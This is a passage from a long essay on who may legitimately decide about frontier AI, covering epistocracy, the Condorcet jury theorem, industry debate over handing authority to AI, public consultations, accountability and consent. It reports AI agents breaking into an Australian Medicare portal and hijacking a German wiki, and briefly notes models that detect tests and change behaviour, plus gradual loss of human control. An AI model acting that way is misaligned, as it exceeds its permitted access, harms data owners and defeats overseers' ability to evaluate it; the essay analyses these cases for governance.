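The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, in another way. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes him agreeing that superior knowledge does not justify giving anyone power. He argues that incompetence can justify withholding it. If a jury ignores the evidence and convicts a man of murder on a whim, he can fairly object to the verdict without claiming that anyone in particular should have judged him. Voters also impose their decisions on other people by force, so Brennan thinks those people have a right to competent voters. In his view, allowing only the well-informed to vote might still be unjust, but less so than universal suffrage.

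Brennan's argument avoids Estlund's objection and challenges democratic control of AI. By his reasoning, a legislature that banned a useful medical model because it misunderstood how the model worked would wrong the patients who needed it.

But the argument is an equally serious problem for developers. A juror who will earn money from a conviction should not sit on the jury, however well he understands the evidence. And if Ball is right that nobody can guarantee how the most advanced systems will behave, perhaps nobody is competent to release them. It would then be wrong to let the best-informed company go ahead merely because everyone else knows less. Another problem is that whoever sets the competence test gains a good deal of power over the result.

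Anne Jeffrey proposes a compromise in which expert institutions may issue directives as long as they leave citizens several workable options. For AI, a panel of scientists might rule out the release plans it considered reckless and let a legislature choose among the rest. The legislature's discretion would depend on how many plans the panel allowed.

### Whether many voters can know more than one expert

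So far the argument has assumed that experts judge better than the public. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet found a reason to doubt this. Let an odd number *n* of voters choose between two options, one of which is right. If each voter independently has a probability *p* of choosing correctly, the probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where *k* runs from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. With three voters, each right 55% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.166 and exactly two with probability 0.408. The majority is therefore right 57% of the time, slightly more often than any one of them. The advantage grows with the number of voters.

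| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The majority of a group of 101 people, each only slightly more likely to be right than a coin flip, can be right more often than an expert who is right 80% of the time. If each person is slightly less likely to be right than a coin flip, the majority will almost always be wrong once the group is large enough.

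Nobody knows which column describes the public on questions about AI. On an unfamiliar technical question, people may share a misconception, perhaps from films about robots, and so do worse than chance.

They are also unlikely to judge independently, since many will follow the same news or ask the same chatbot. Suppose that half the time all 101 voters copy one source that is right 55% of the time, and otherwise they judge independently. The majority is then right only about 70% of the time, less often than the expert.

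The requirement of a single right answer is not met either. A developer can release a model, delay it, weaken it or restrict it to certain customers, and people who disagree about acceptable risk judge these options by different standards.

The theorem also applies to experts. If five of them are each right 80% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right 94% of the time, more often than the crowd of 101. AI researchers probably share too many errors to reach that figure, but Condorcet's reasoning is still a stronger argument against leaving a decision to one company than against leaving it to experts.

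Dahl defends democracy on the ground that taking part in making the laws one lives under is a basic freedom, which only the guardians would have under guardianship. He adds that a people learns from its mistakes and becomes more responsible by governing itself. Neither argument depends on the wisdom of crowds, but the second is weaker for AI than for most subjects, because nobody would learn from a mistake that killed everyone.

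### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the industry argued about whether AI systems should be guardians over people. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity should, in many cases, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. As she describes their reasoning, once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show that they are safer. She also described an old product slide, made public in a lawsuit, that summed up Anthropic's "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

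Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints his post in full. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He has a mixed view of letting AI carry out specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, because it could save many lives but could also put people out of work, and AI that builds its own successors might improve too fast for people to control.

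*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its report. The evidence about Amodei himself is thin. Mills relied on unnamed sources for the views inside the company, and a phrase on a slide could be a joke. Amodei's remark in February that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" should go to AI fits his distinction if he meant tasks like driving. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". This idea fits the distinction less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, although he offered it as one possibility and said that the criteria could come from human values.

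Other executives argued for human control. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said that curing cancer but losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating such slogans while building much the same products as everyone else. He has a point about the products, but OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* makes a specific proposal, which is to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, even if it is perfectly aligned with human values. It says that society must decide the limit, but doesn't name anyone who could decide on society's behalf.

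Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing is useful, but a task can involve a governing decision. Imagine a city where human drivers kill 100 people a year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot. Automated cars would kill 50 people a year, 20 in cars and 30 on foot. Driving is a task, and the machines do it better. But the city's government should decide whether it may save 60 people in cars if 10 more pedestrians will die, and whether to ban human drivers.

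Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even small steps in replacing human labour and thinking with AI can add up, weakening people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. In *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay that gives his own views, Ball describes how this could happen. If a company's AI does nearly everything better than its staff, and people only slow it down, the company's owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If the owners of every company reason this way, people lose control of commerce without anyone having proposed it.

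It would help here to distinguish, as Dahl does, between delegating authority, which lets people take it back, and alienating it, which leaves revolution as the only way to recover it. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights has delegated the job. If after twenty years nobody remembers how to run them without AI, the city still has the legal right to take the job back but can no longer exercise that right.

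### What follows for human experts

Amodei argues that an AI would not be entitled to govern people even if it made better decisions than they do. If he is right, it is hard to see how a much smaller advantage in judgement could entitle an AI company's staff to govern them.

Governor Wes Moore of Maryland told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". On that view, machines are disqualified from ruling because they are machines, and human experts could still have a claim to rule. But Amodei appeals to self-determination, which people lack under experts they cannot remove, even if those experts are human. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* similarly complains that Ball's remedies for the loss of human control would leave knowledge of AI to a trusted few.

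One could also consistently accept the conclusion Amodei rejects, that whoever judges best should rule, whether human or not. But a developer that did so could claim power only until something else judged better. It would have to give way to any regulator that judges better today, and perhaps to its own model later.

Amodei warns against AI companies seizing power and does not claim that his company should govern. He says no single decision-maker should control decisions about automation, since some belong to society, some to governments, some to companies and some to individuals. Somebody still has to decide which belong to whom, and Obsolete objects that a democratic process would have started with whether to build the technology at all. If Anthropic decides for itself that training a riskier model is one of the company's own decisions, it is making a governing decision, because it is setting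 the limits of its own authority.

A developer's scientists can estimate the risks of a model, run it, and shut it down in an emergency, but their skill at these tasks does not entitle them to decide how much risk other people should bear. Their role is like that of doctors whose patient has agreed to an operation. She can leave the choice of anaesthetic to them, and they may act without asking her if her heart stops.

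Amodei may go too far when he says that society should "never" trade legitimacy for security. Taken literally, that would make it wrong for an engineer without authority to evacuate a town before a flood, though her knowledge would not justify her still running the town a year later.

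## Whether willingness to discuss decisions makes them acceptable

AI companies publish a good deal about how they make decisions. Anthropic has published Claude's constitution online, and OpenAI has published its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In November 2026 Amodei reminded his critics that he had written hundreds of pages of essays constantly calling for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI.

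This openness suggests another defence of the companies' power, one that does not depend on how much they know:

1. People have less reason to object to a decision if the decider explains it and listens to them.
2. Frontier developers explain many of their decisions and invite comment.
3. They sometimes change their plans as a result.
4. So people cannot fairly complain that developers simply impose decisions on them.

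Most employees would agree with the first step if they compared a boss who explains things with one who doesn't. But willingness to discuss a decision can mean several things. Suppose a head teacher wants lessons to start at 7.30. She could announce the change (disclosing), give her reasons (explaining), or hold a meeting at which parents might change her mind (listening). She could also let a parents' council veto the plan (sharing the decision). If the school's governors can dismiss her for handling it badly, she is removable. Most of these can occur without the others. For example, a head who meets parents every week may still be impossible to dismiss.

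### Taking part and holding to account

In the 1960s, several American programmes for poor neighbourhoods promised residents a part in the planning. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranked the forms this participation took in practice on eight rungs, by how much power citizens had over the result.

On the two lowest rungs, people only appear to take part. Officials put residents on a committee to win their support (manipulation) or treat a grievance as a personal failing (therapy). In one case, a hospital doctor sent a sick baby home and the baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to the local agency, its board invited him to child care classes.

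Arnstein calls the next three rungs tokenism. Officials inform people, consult them, or give them a few advisory seats (placation), but keep the right to decide. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs. They negotiate with officials in a partnership, hold most of the seats under delegated power, and run the programme under citizen control.

People can be brought to accept a decision by an explanation they don't understand, as happened at a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. The city planned six playgrounds for small children in a neighbourhood that was half black and half white. Black representatives pointed out that four of them were to go in the white half. An official replied at length about land prices and available property. Most residents did not understand the reply, but they gave in and endorsed the plan.

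Arnstein still thinks consultation can improve decisions, even when planners start it. Planners in Denver noticed that local shopkeepers overcharged poor customers, and assumed that the residents needed lessons in shopping. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit, offered advice and cashed welfare cheques. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

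Arnstein admits that her ladder is a simplification and real life might have 150 rungs. The ladder also measures how much power citizens have, not how much they should have. For example, neighbours have a good claim to help plan a clinic, but not to direct the surgeon.

Arnstein was mostly concerned with what happens before a decision. Accountability comes afterwards, as the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must tell the forum what it did and why. The forum can then question the actor and debate whether the conduct was right. The forum then passes judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

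The consequences can include fines, a minister's resignation, or the collapse of an official's reputation under questioning on television. Someone other than the forum can impose them, as when parliament acts on an ombudsman's report. Bovens also allows that actors may take on the obligation voluntarily, as with a voluntary audit, so a private company could in principle be accountable without a law, though it couldn't be free to give whatever account it likes.

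By this definition, publishing a report is not accountability if nobody has the standing to question the company about it. Consultation is not accountability either, because the people consulted contribute to a future decision rather than judge one the company has already made. A minister can be fully accountable for a policy without having consulted anyone about it.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, used Bovens's conditions to rate existing ways of governing AI. American regulation of AI medical devices rated well, because manufacturers have to submit evidence before they can sell a device, advisory committees discuss products in public, and the regulator can withdraw its approval. Software that predicts reoffending, such as COMPAS, rated worse, because its maker treats the method as a trade secret and there is no established forum where it has to justify errors.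 Rost stresses that these ratings are one analyst's judgement, but they show that a regulator can apply all three conditions to at least some AI.

### Why people are owed reasons

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that those who govern others have a duty to explain their decisions when the stakes are high. The people they govern must be able to find out whether that power meets his "how" and "who" standards, and they can do so only if they learn how the powerful made their decisions and who allowed them to. This is a stronger reason for openness than people's usual wish to know why someone has made a decision about them.

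He supports this with an invented town that wants 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random, notifies each one privately and keeps no record. A stranger then tells a resident to pick up some rubbish that he did not drop. If she is a constable, he has some reason to obey, but she cannot show that she is. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority. Even if she did have authority and merely lacked proof, that would not help a passer-by decide whether to support her or ignore her.

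Lazar compares authorising someone to giving consent. People who agree to something in ignorance have hardly consented to it, and they cannot withdraw their consent if they do not know it is still in force. He also thinks that a community governs itself less when it does not understand why its representatives act as they do. In his example, a man who makes every decision by his horoscope and happens to do well is less in charge of his life than someone who makes the same choices and understands them.

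Since the duty comes from democracy, Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole, not only to the person affected by a decision. For example, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent out thousands of automated demands for the repayment of benefits, and a lawsuit revealed that the system had improperly averaged people's incomes. Every Australian had reason to object, including those who had never claimed a benefit.

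The explanation must let a reasonably competent citizen judge whether the power is legitimate. It need not cover every technical detail or decision. Abiri similarly asks for a public framework that ordinary people can understand, not a way to dissect each output. Anthropic would therefore have to say what rules Claude follows and who wrote them, but would not have to explain each refusal. Lazar calls the publication of Claude's constitution a step forward but adds that how Claude applies it remains obscure.

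One objection is that results matter more than explanations. Most patients would prefer a drug that works for unknown reasons to a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar answers that doctors can test the drug in trials, and that patients have good reason to trust doctors who want them to recover. Outsiders often cannot check an AI company's decisions this way, and the company's interests may differ from theirs.

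Explanations may also be unreliable. People often invent reasons for their choices afterwards, and Rost notes that recent models can detect a test and adjust their behaviour, so even full access to a model may not reveal how it will act. Lazar responds to the worry about people by arguing that an institution can report the procedure it followed, the evidence it used and who signed the decision, without anyone having to examine private motives. This works for a company's decision to release a model, but less well for the model's own behaviour, which the company may not understand either.

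Lazar treats explanation as necessary for legitimate power but not sufficient. A good explanation may even show that the power is not legitimate, since it should include an "audit trail" from each decision back to the people who authorised it. For Anthropic's decision to train a model, the trail leads to the company's executives and directors, who have no mandate from the public.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas also connects legitimacy with discussion. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. In such a discussion, nobody may exclude or threaten others, any participant may raise any topic and challenge any claim, and the outcome depends on which argument is better.

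No real discussion meets these conditions, and universal agreement is no more likely here than in Wolff's unanimous democracy. Habermas did not think that companies or officials could carry out his test by imagining people's agreement, though a developer might do that instead of asking them if the test required only that people *could* agree. In his account, citizens argue in the press, in associations and in the street, and courts and elected legislatures turn the results into binding decisions. Public argument can influence those decisions but does not replace the institutions that make them.

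Rainer Forst, who studied under Habermas, argues in *The Right to Justification* (2007) that every person has a right to reasons for the rules and institutions that bind them. The reasons must be reciprocal, so nobody may claim a privilege they deny to others or assume that others share their interests. They must also be general, so nobody may exclude the objections of people the rule affects.

A company can't easily meet Forst's test by arguing that it may expose everyone to some risk because it is more careful than its rivals. For this to be a reciprocal reason, Anthropic would have to accept the same argument from OpenAI, or from a Chinese laboratory that sincerely thought the same of itself. A company that would reject the argument from a rival needs to show how its own case differs, in terms that outsiders can accept.

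### What developers have asked the public

The largest AI companies have asked the public about their models several times. The figures below come from the companies' own reports.

| Consultation | Who took part | What they did | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | About 1,000 American adults | Wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them | Two research models, and later a principle in Claude's constitution |
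| OpenAI, Democratic Inputs to AI (2023–24) | Ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants | Ran their own experiments with $100,000 each | No binding results, but a new team at OpenAI to continue the work |
| OpenAI, collective alignment (2025) | More than 1,000 people worldwide | Ranked possible answers to sensitive questions | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Meta, Community Forum on generative AI (2023) | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Discussed chatbots in small groups | Meta said the results would inform its work |

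Anthropic's experiment had the clearest connection to a model. The company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask people to help choose rules for a chatbot, using Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's. The software found two groups with different voting patterns, and the researchers built a "public constitution" from statements that both groups supported. Roughly half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution, but it put more weight on impartiality and the needs of disabled people.

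Anthropic then trained one small model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution. The two did about equally well at language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and religion. So ordinary people can evidently help write a model's rules without making the model worse. The effect on the Claude that customers use was much smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights from this research.

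A drawback of requiring support from both groups is that the constitution left out questions that divided them, such as whether a model should put the common good above individual liberty. A company can reasonably avoid taking sides on these questions, but users will still raise them with Claude, and Anthropic then decides how Claude should handle them.

One of the outside teams that received OpenAI's grants, the Meaning Alignment Institute, used a chatbot to interview 500 Americans about what ChatGPT should consider when, for example, a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion. OpenAI said beforehand that it did not intend the experiments to be binding, at least for now. In its 2025 project, OpenAI compared participants' rankings with what its Model Spec implied and drafted possible amendments where the two differed. It adopted some of these and rejected or postponed others.

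Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, whose method addresses a weakness of ordinary surveys, which is that respondents may not have had a chance to think about the subject. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups and questioned experts, and the researchers surveyed them before and after. However, it is hard to trace any particular feature of Meta's models to what the participants said.

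On Arnstein's ladder, all these exercises are consultation, or at most placation, because the companies chose what to do with the answers. The companies asked people how a chatbot should behave, but none asked whether to build more powerful models, how fast to build them, what risk of catastrophe to accept, or whether to sell models to armies.

Meta's forum suggests that people can form views on more than how a chatbot should behave if they have time and good information. A developer could say that it asked only about behavior because an hour online is enough to form a view about that, but not about the future of a technology. However, the difficulty of a question doesn't explain why a company should answer it for everyone else.

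### Who writes the question

Many surveys in Arnstein's day found that poor mothers most wanted playgrounds for small children, but most of the mothers had answered without knowing what else they could have. Arnstein thought they asked for something small because they might get it, and that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was an option.

In 1962, the American scholars Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people exercise power both by winning disputes and by keeping disputes off the agenda, so that public debate covers only questions that are harmless to them.

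Even a binding vote may give people little power if someone else writes the proposal, as the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978. Suppose a developer asks a citizens' panel to approve a period of outside testing before it releases a model. Everyone on the panel thinks 20 weeks would be right. The developer wants two, and will do no outside testing if the panel rejects its proposal. A panellist who wants to get as close to 20 weeks as possible will prefer a proposal of *x* weeks to no testing whenever

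|*x* − 20| < |0 − 20|,

which holds for any *x* between 0 and 40. The developer proposes two weeks and the panel approves. The developer can now truthfully say that the public backed its plan unanimously, although the panel wanted ten times as much testing.

If the panel could amend the proposal, it would choose 20 weeks. But if the vote were only advisory, the developer could still test for two weeks. People therefore need some control over both the question they are asked and how their answer is used. The AI companies kept control of both in their consultations, although Anthropic let participants write most of the statements.

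Defenders of discussion can reply that a company cannot control an argument once it has started. Critics can quote a published safety policy when the company breaks it. Experts find errors, journalists ask awkward questions, and eventually a legislature may act. Arnstein similarly says that some residents who had sat through too many sham meetings learned how the process worked and began to demand real power.

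Events in 2026 partly support this. A swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. But Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company then said publicly that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

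So public argument did change what OpenAI said about its duties, but Reuters and the employees started that argument, not OpenAI. The reply is convincing for discussion that a company does not control. It is much less convincing when the company picks the topics, because OpenAI would probably not have picked the wiki incident.

### Lovely's challenge to Amodei

The journalist Garrison Lovely put the point about the agenda to Amodei in November 2026, after Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI. Lovely complains in Obsolete that nobody voted on whether to build such a technology, and he thinks people would refuse if they had the chance. In his view, Amodei has decided for everyone else and offers them, at best, some later input, which Lovely calls "dressed up 'market research'".

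Lovely asked Amodei whether the American public, or any other, would choose to build a technology meant to replace its labour. He also asked whether any public would allow AI to improve itself if a citizens' assembly or a referendum could decide. He quoted Jack Clark, Amodei's co-founder, who once wrote that AI is anti-democratic because it needs so much capital. Amodei had not replied when Lovely published the exchange.

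Lovely's best argument is about timing. On a podcast in February, Amodei suggested representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, but said he would not do this today because legislatures are too slow. In September a CBS reporter asked whether he would hand the technology over to the government. He said a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could, and he preferred oversight by a combination of democracies, which he called "the work of years". But he has written that AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2027. If he is right about both, the most important decisions will be made before the institutions that are supposed to make them are ready.

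Amodei argues that others would build advanced AI anyway. If he is right, a national vote against building it would decide only who builds it, not whether it exists. Electorates could still influence how companies build and use it. He has also asked for outside evaluators and binding rules, and his proposal to slow AI down could give governments some of the time they lack.

A defender might add that democracies rarely vote on a technology before someone invents it. Nobody held a referendum on the printing press or the internet. Elected governments can usually regulate or ban a product later. The American government, for example, could forbid Anthropic from training new models.

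This is a reasonable answer to the claim that Amodei opposes democratic control, but a less satisfactory one to Lovely's main complaint. The argument that others would build AI anyway, if it works, justifies going ahead without the public's agreement, but it does not show that the public agreed. It also depends on Anthropic's own judgements about rivals. And a later ban is a poor remedy for a technology that could do irreversible harm first, a danger that Amodei himself describes and that the printing press did not pose. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who developed the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use.

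Lovely's questions are flawed too. He asks whether people would vote for a technology "designed to replace their labor", and many would say no. They might well say yes if asked about a technology that could cure their parents' cancer. Both descriptions leave out something important, so Lovely's prediction about the public is as hard to rely on as a company's consultation. Opinion polls have the same problem with wording. The citizens' assembly he mentions would be a fairer way to find out what the public wants, provided that neither he nor Amodei wrote the question or picked the experts.

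He accepts that people might sensibly leave some decisions to machines that decide better than they do. But he objects to "a tiny group of technologists" making that choice for everyone, permanently.

### The Medicare portal

In one Australian case, OpenAI had to answer to others for what its AI did. The company was using an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the agent's task was to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

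OpenAI was late to meet Bovens's first condition, which is to provide information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of official emails and messages. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, which was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of it. It emailed an address that the public uses to report security flaws, and nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon. Australia's deputy prime minister had met Altman about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

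OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. This is a fair reason for a few days' delay, since an early report might have been wrong. But the agency could not look for damage or fix the flaw until it knew about it. The agency took the portal offline within hours of confirming the flaw.

The accuracy of the information is also in some doubt. OpenAI's email said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials such as passwords. Dinheiro Vivo reports that the agent did view credentials. That report may draw on later findings or be mistaken, and an outsider who has only the company's account cannot easily tell which.

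On October 6 Kwon appeared in Sydney before a parliamentary committee of 12 Labor, Liberal and independent members, who could ask whatever they liked, unlike participants in a company's consultation. They asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. Kwon answered that his colleagues had seen the breach as a technical matter and so looked for technical staff to tell. He agreed that this was "not good enough", as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

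Altman declined to appear before the committee, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. The committee still got direct answers from a senior executive, but OpenAI influenced who appeared.

The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, judged the incident "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI apologised and suffered bad publicity around the world, which is a consequence in Bovens's sense. It also changed its conduct. Kwon said the company now monitored models in training in real time and would notify victims before it fully understood what had happened. It had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

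OpenAI received no formal penalty. HeadTopics reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was unlikely to face consequences for a breach the prime minister considered minor. In November the government announced plans for a new regulator that could impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but those penalties would apply to later incidents.

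OpenAI was therefore accountable to some extent, and the hearing achieved more than a consultation would have. But the process started only because the company chose to report itself, and a company that kept quiet might have avoided the hearing. Severely punishing every company that reports itself could lead more of them to keep quiet, which may be why the Australian plan is expected to give some protection to companies that report in time.

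The Australian government also handled the case imperfectly. The prime minister's office did not hear of the email until nine days after it arrived. The official in charge of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without "mutual agreement". He may have wanted time to secure the system, but this would have let the agency and the company decide together what the public learned. The government later published 18 recommendations from its review of the incident and accepted them all. It did not release the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

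Still, Australians know about the nine days because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents and a minister had to table them in parliament. They can also vote the government out, but they have no such power over OpenAI, whose executive came to Sydney because the company wanted to keep Australia's trust. The owners of a small German wiki would probably find it much harder to get him to visit and answer questions.

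## Consent, consumer choice and public opinion

The Australian committee could question OpenAI only after its agent had broken into the Medicare portal. Nobody had asked Australians beforehand whether they accepted that risk. A developer can reply that the public has agreed to AI by using it and by electing governments that allow it. If that were true, it would be a better defence than the others, because people have little reason to complain about a power they agreed to.

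Consent is agreement given with adequate information and a real chance to refuse. It can change what one person may do to another. For example, a surgeon who operates on a patient commits assault unless the patient has agreed.

### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

People give express consent when they sign a form or say yes. AI users do so by accepting a company's terms of service. Few read the terms, but they do accept, in some sense, that the chatbot may refuse requests and that the company may close their account. But the terms cover only the existing product, not the company's decision to train a more dangerous one, and a customer could not consent to that decision on her neighbour's behalf anyway.

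John Locke relied on tacit consent, which people give by their conduct, because few citizens expressly agree to obey their government. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he held that anyone who enjoys some part of a country consents to its laws for as long as he does so. Owning land there, lodging for a week or travelling freely on the highway is enough. By the same reasoning, a patient whose doctor uses AI to read her scans might have consented to AI.

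David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on small daily wages has no real choice about leaving his country. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man on a ship consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, though others carried him on while he slept and he could leave only by leaping into the ocean and drowning.

Tacit consent can be genuine. The philosopher A. John Simmons (1979) imagines a chairman who proposes a new time for a meeting and asks for objections. The attendees' silence counts as consent because they know what he is asking, have time to speak and can object with little effort or risk.

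Users of AI meet these conditions for some things. Someone who dislikes how ChatGPT answers can easily cancel her subscription, so by staying she plausibly accepts the product's ordinary faults. She is less free to leave if her employer insists that she use it. Cancelling would not remove her exposure to the risk of catastrophe, which she shares with a neighbour who has never used a chatbot. In that respect, both are like the passenger on Hume's ship, who cannot safely leave.

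Resignation can also be mistaken for consent, since people may expect a technology they haven't agreed to. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to build superhuman AI, half of Americans expect developers to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, expects AI to come and fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. He told the Associated Press that there wasn't "anything I can do to control it", in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

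That leaves hypothetical consent, which is what people would agree to if asked under suitable conditions. It justifies operating on an unconscious accident victim, who cannot answer and almost certainly wants to live, but a surgeon has to ask a patient who is awake. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Any good reasons people would have to agree may support the decision, but they help meet Lazar's "what" standard, not his "who" standard.

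It is also far from clear that people would agree. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) concludes from a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans that they do not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. She also quotes Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic and expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable. "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," he said. Lin is one employee, but he can't easily claim that people would agree to work he thinks they should be angry about.

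### Whether using AI is a way of voting for it

The November 2026 Townhall article about Anderson Cooper's question offers a different defence, calling the free market another form of democracy. It argues that customers show founders what they want by what they buy, so AI is "already being driven democratically", even if people's actions often contradict what they say. In its account, competition protects the public from tyranny, and the government regulates the effects. The article claims that votes on new technology would stop progress, because fear outweighs everything else and most people cannot imagine what does not yet exist. It cites a remark often attributed to Henry Ford, that if he had asked people what they wanted, they would have said faster horses.

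This is a good argument for most products. Customers who dislike one chatbot can try another the same afternoon, whereas voters who lose an election have to wait years for the next one. It would also be unreasonable to hold a referendum on every software update.

People can use AI without approving of how companies develop it. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 51% of Americans used AI to research topics, up from 37% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, as Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports. In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 57% called AI bad for society, yet 50% called it good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

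People can consistently use a service and want limits on it, though Townhall might call this a contradiction and trust what they do over what they say. Suppose a million people could each gain $10 by using a service, and each person's use causes $20 of harm, spread evenly across all of them. Each person gains by using it whatever the others do, because her share of the harm she causes is a tiny fraction of a cent. But if everyone uses it, each person gains $10 and loses $20. They would therefore have good reason both to buy the service and to vote for limits on it.

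Many users seem to want such limits. In a survey by the University of Southern California's Annenberg school, 73% of daily AI users said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, compared with 76% of non-users, according to *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026).

Markets also give more influence to customers who spend more. A bank that buys 10,000 subscriptions has more influence on a developer than a family with one, and the 27% of Americans who told Quinnipiac that they had never used AI have almost none. This is harmless if non-users are only missing a product they don't want, but it matters if the product endangers them.

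Townhall says the market "punishes bad risks and rewards useful ones". A bakery that poisons its customers soon loses them, but a factory that poisons a river may keep its customers if they live elsewhere. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. If criminals used an AI model to attack a hospital, the patients would suffer even if the hospital had never bought anything from the developer.

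Switching suppliers does not help if all of them pose the same risk. If five developers each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, a worried customer can move from one to another without changing the total. She could look for a more careful company, and a reputation for safety probably does win some business. But if being careful makes the product slower or more expensive, she alone accepts those drawbacks while everyone on Earth shares the extra safety, so most customers have little reason to choose the safer product.

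The threat of punishment also has a limit, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. Its shareholders lose as much from a disaster that costs twice the company's value as from one that costs a hundred times as much, and a large enough disaster would leave no market at all.

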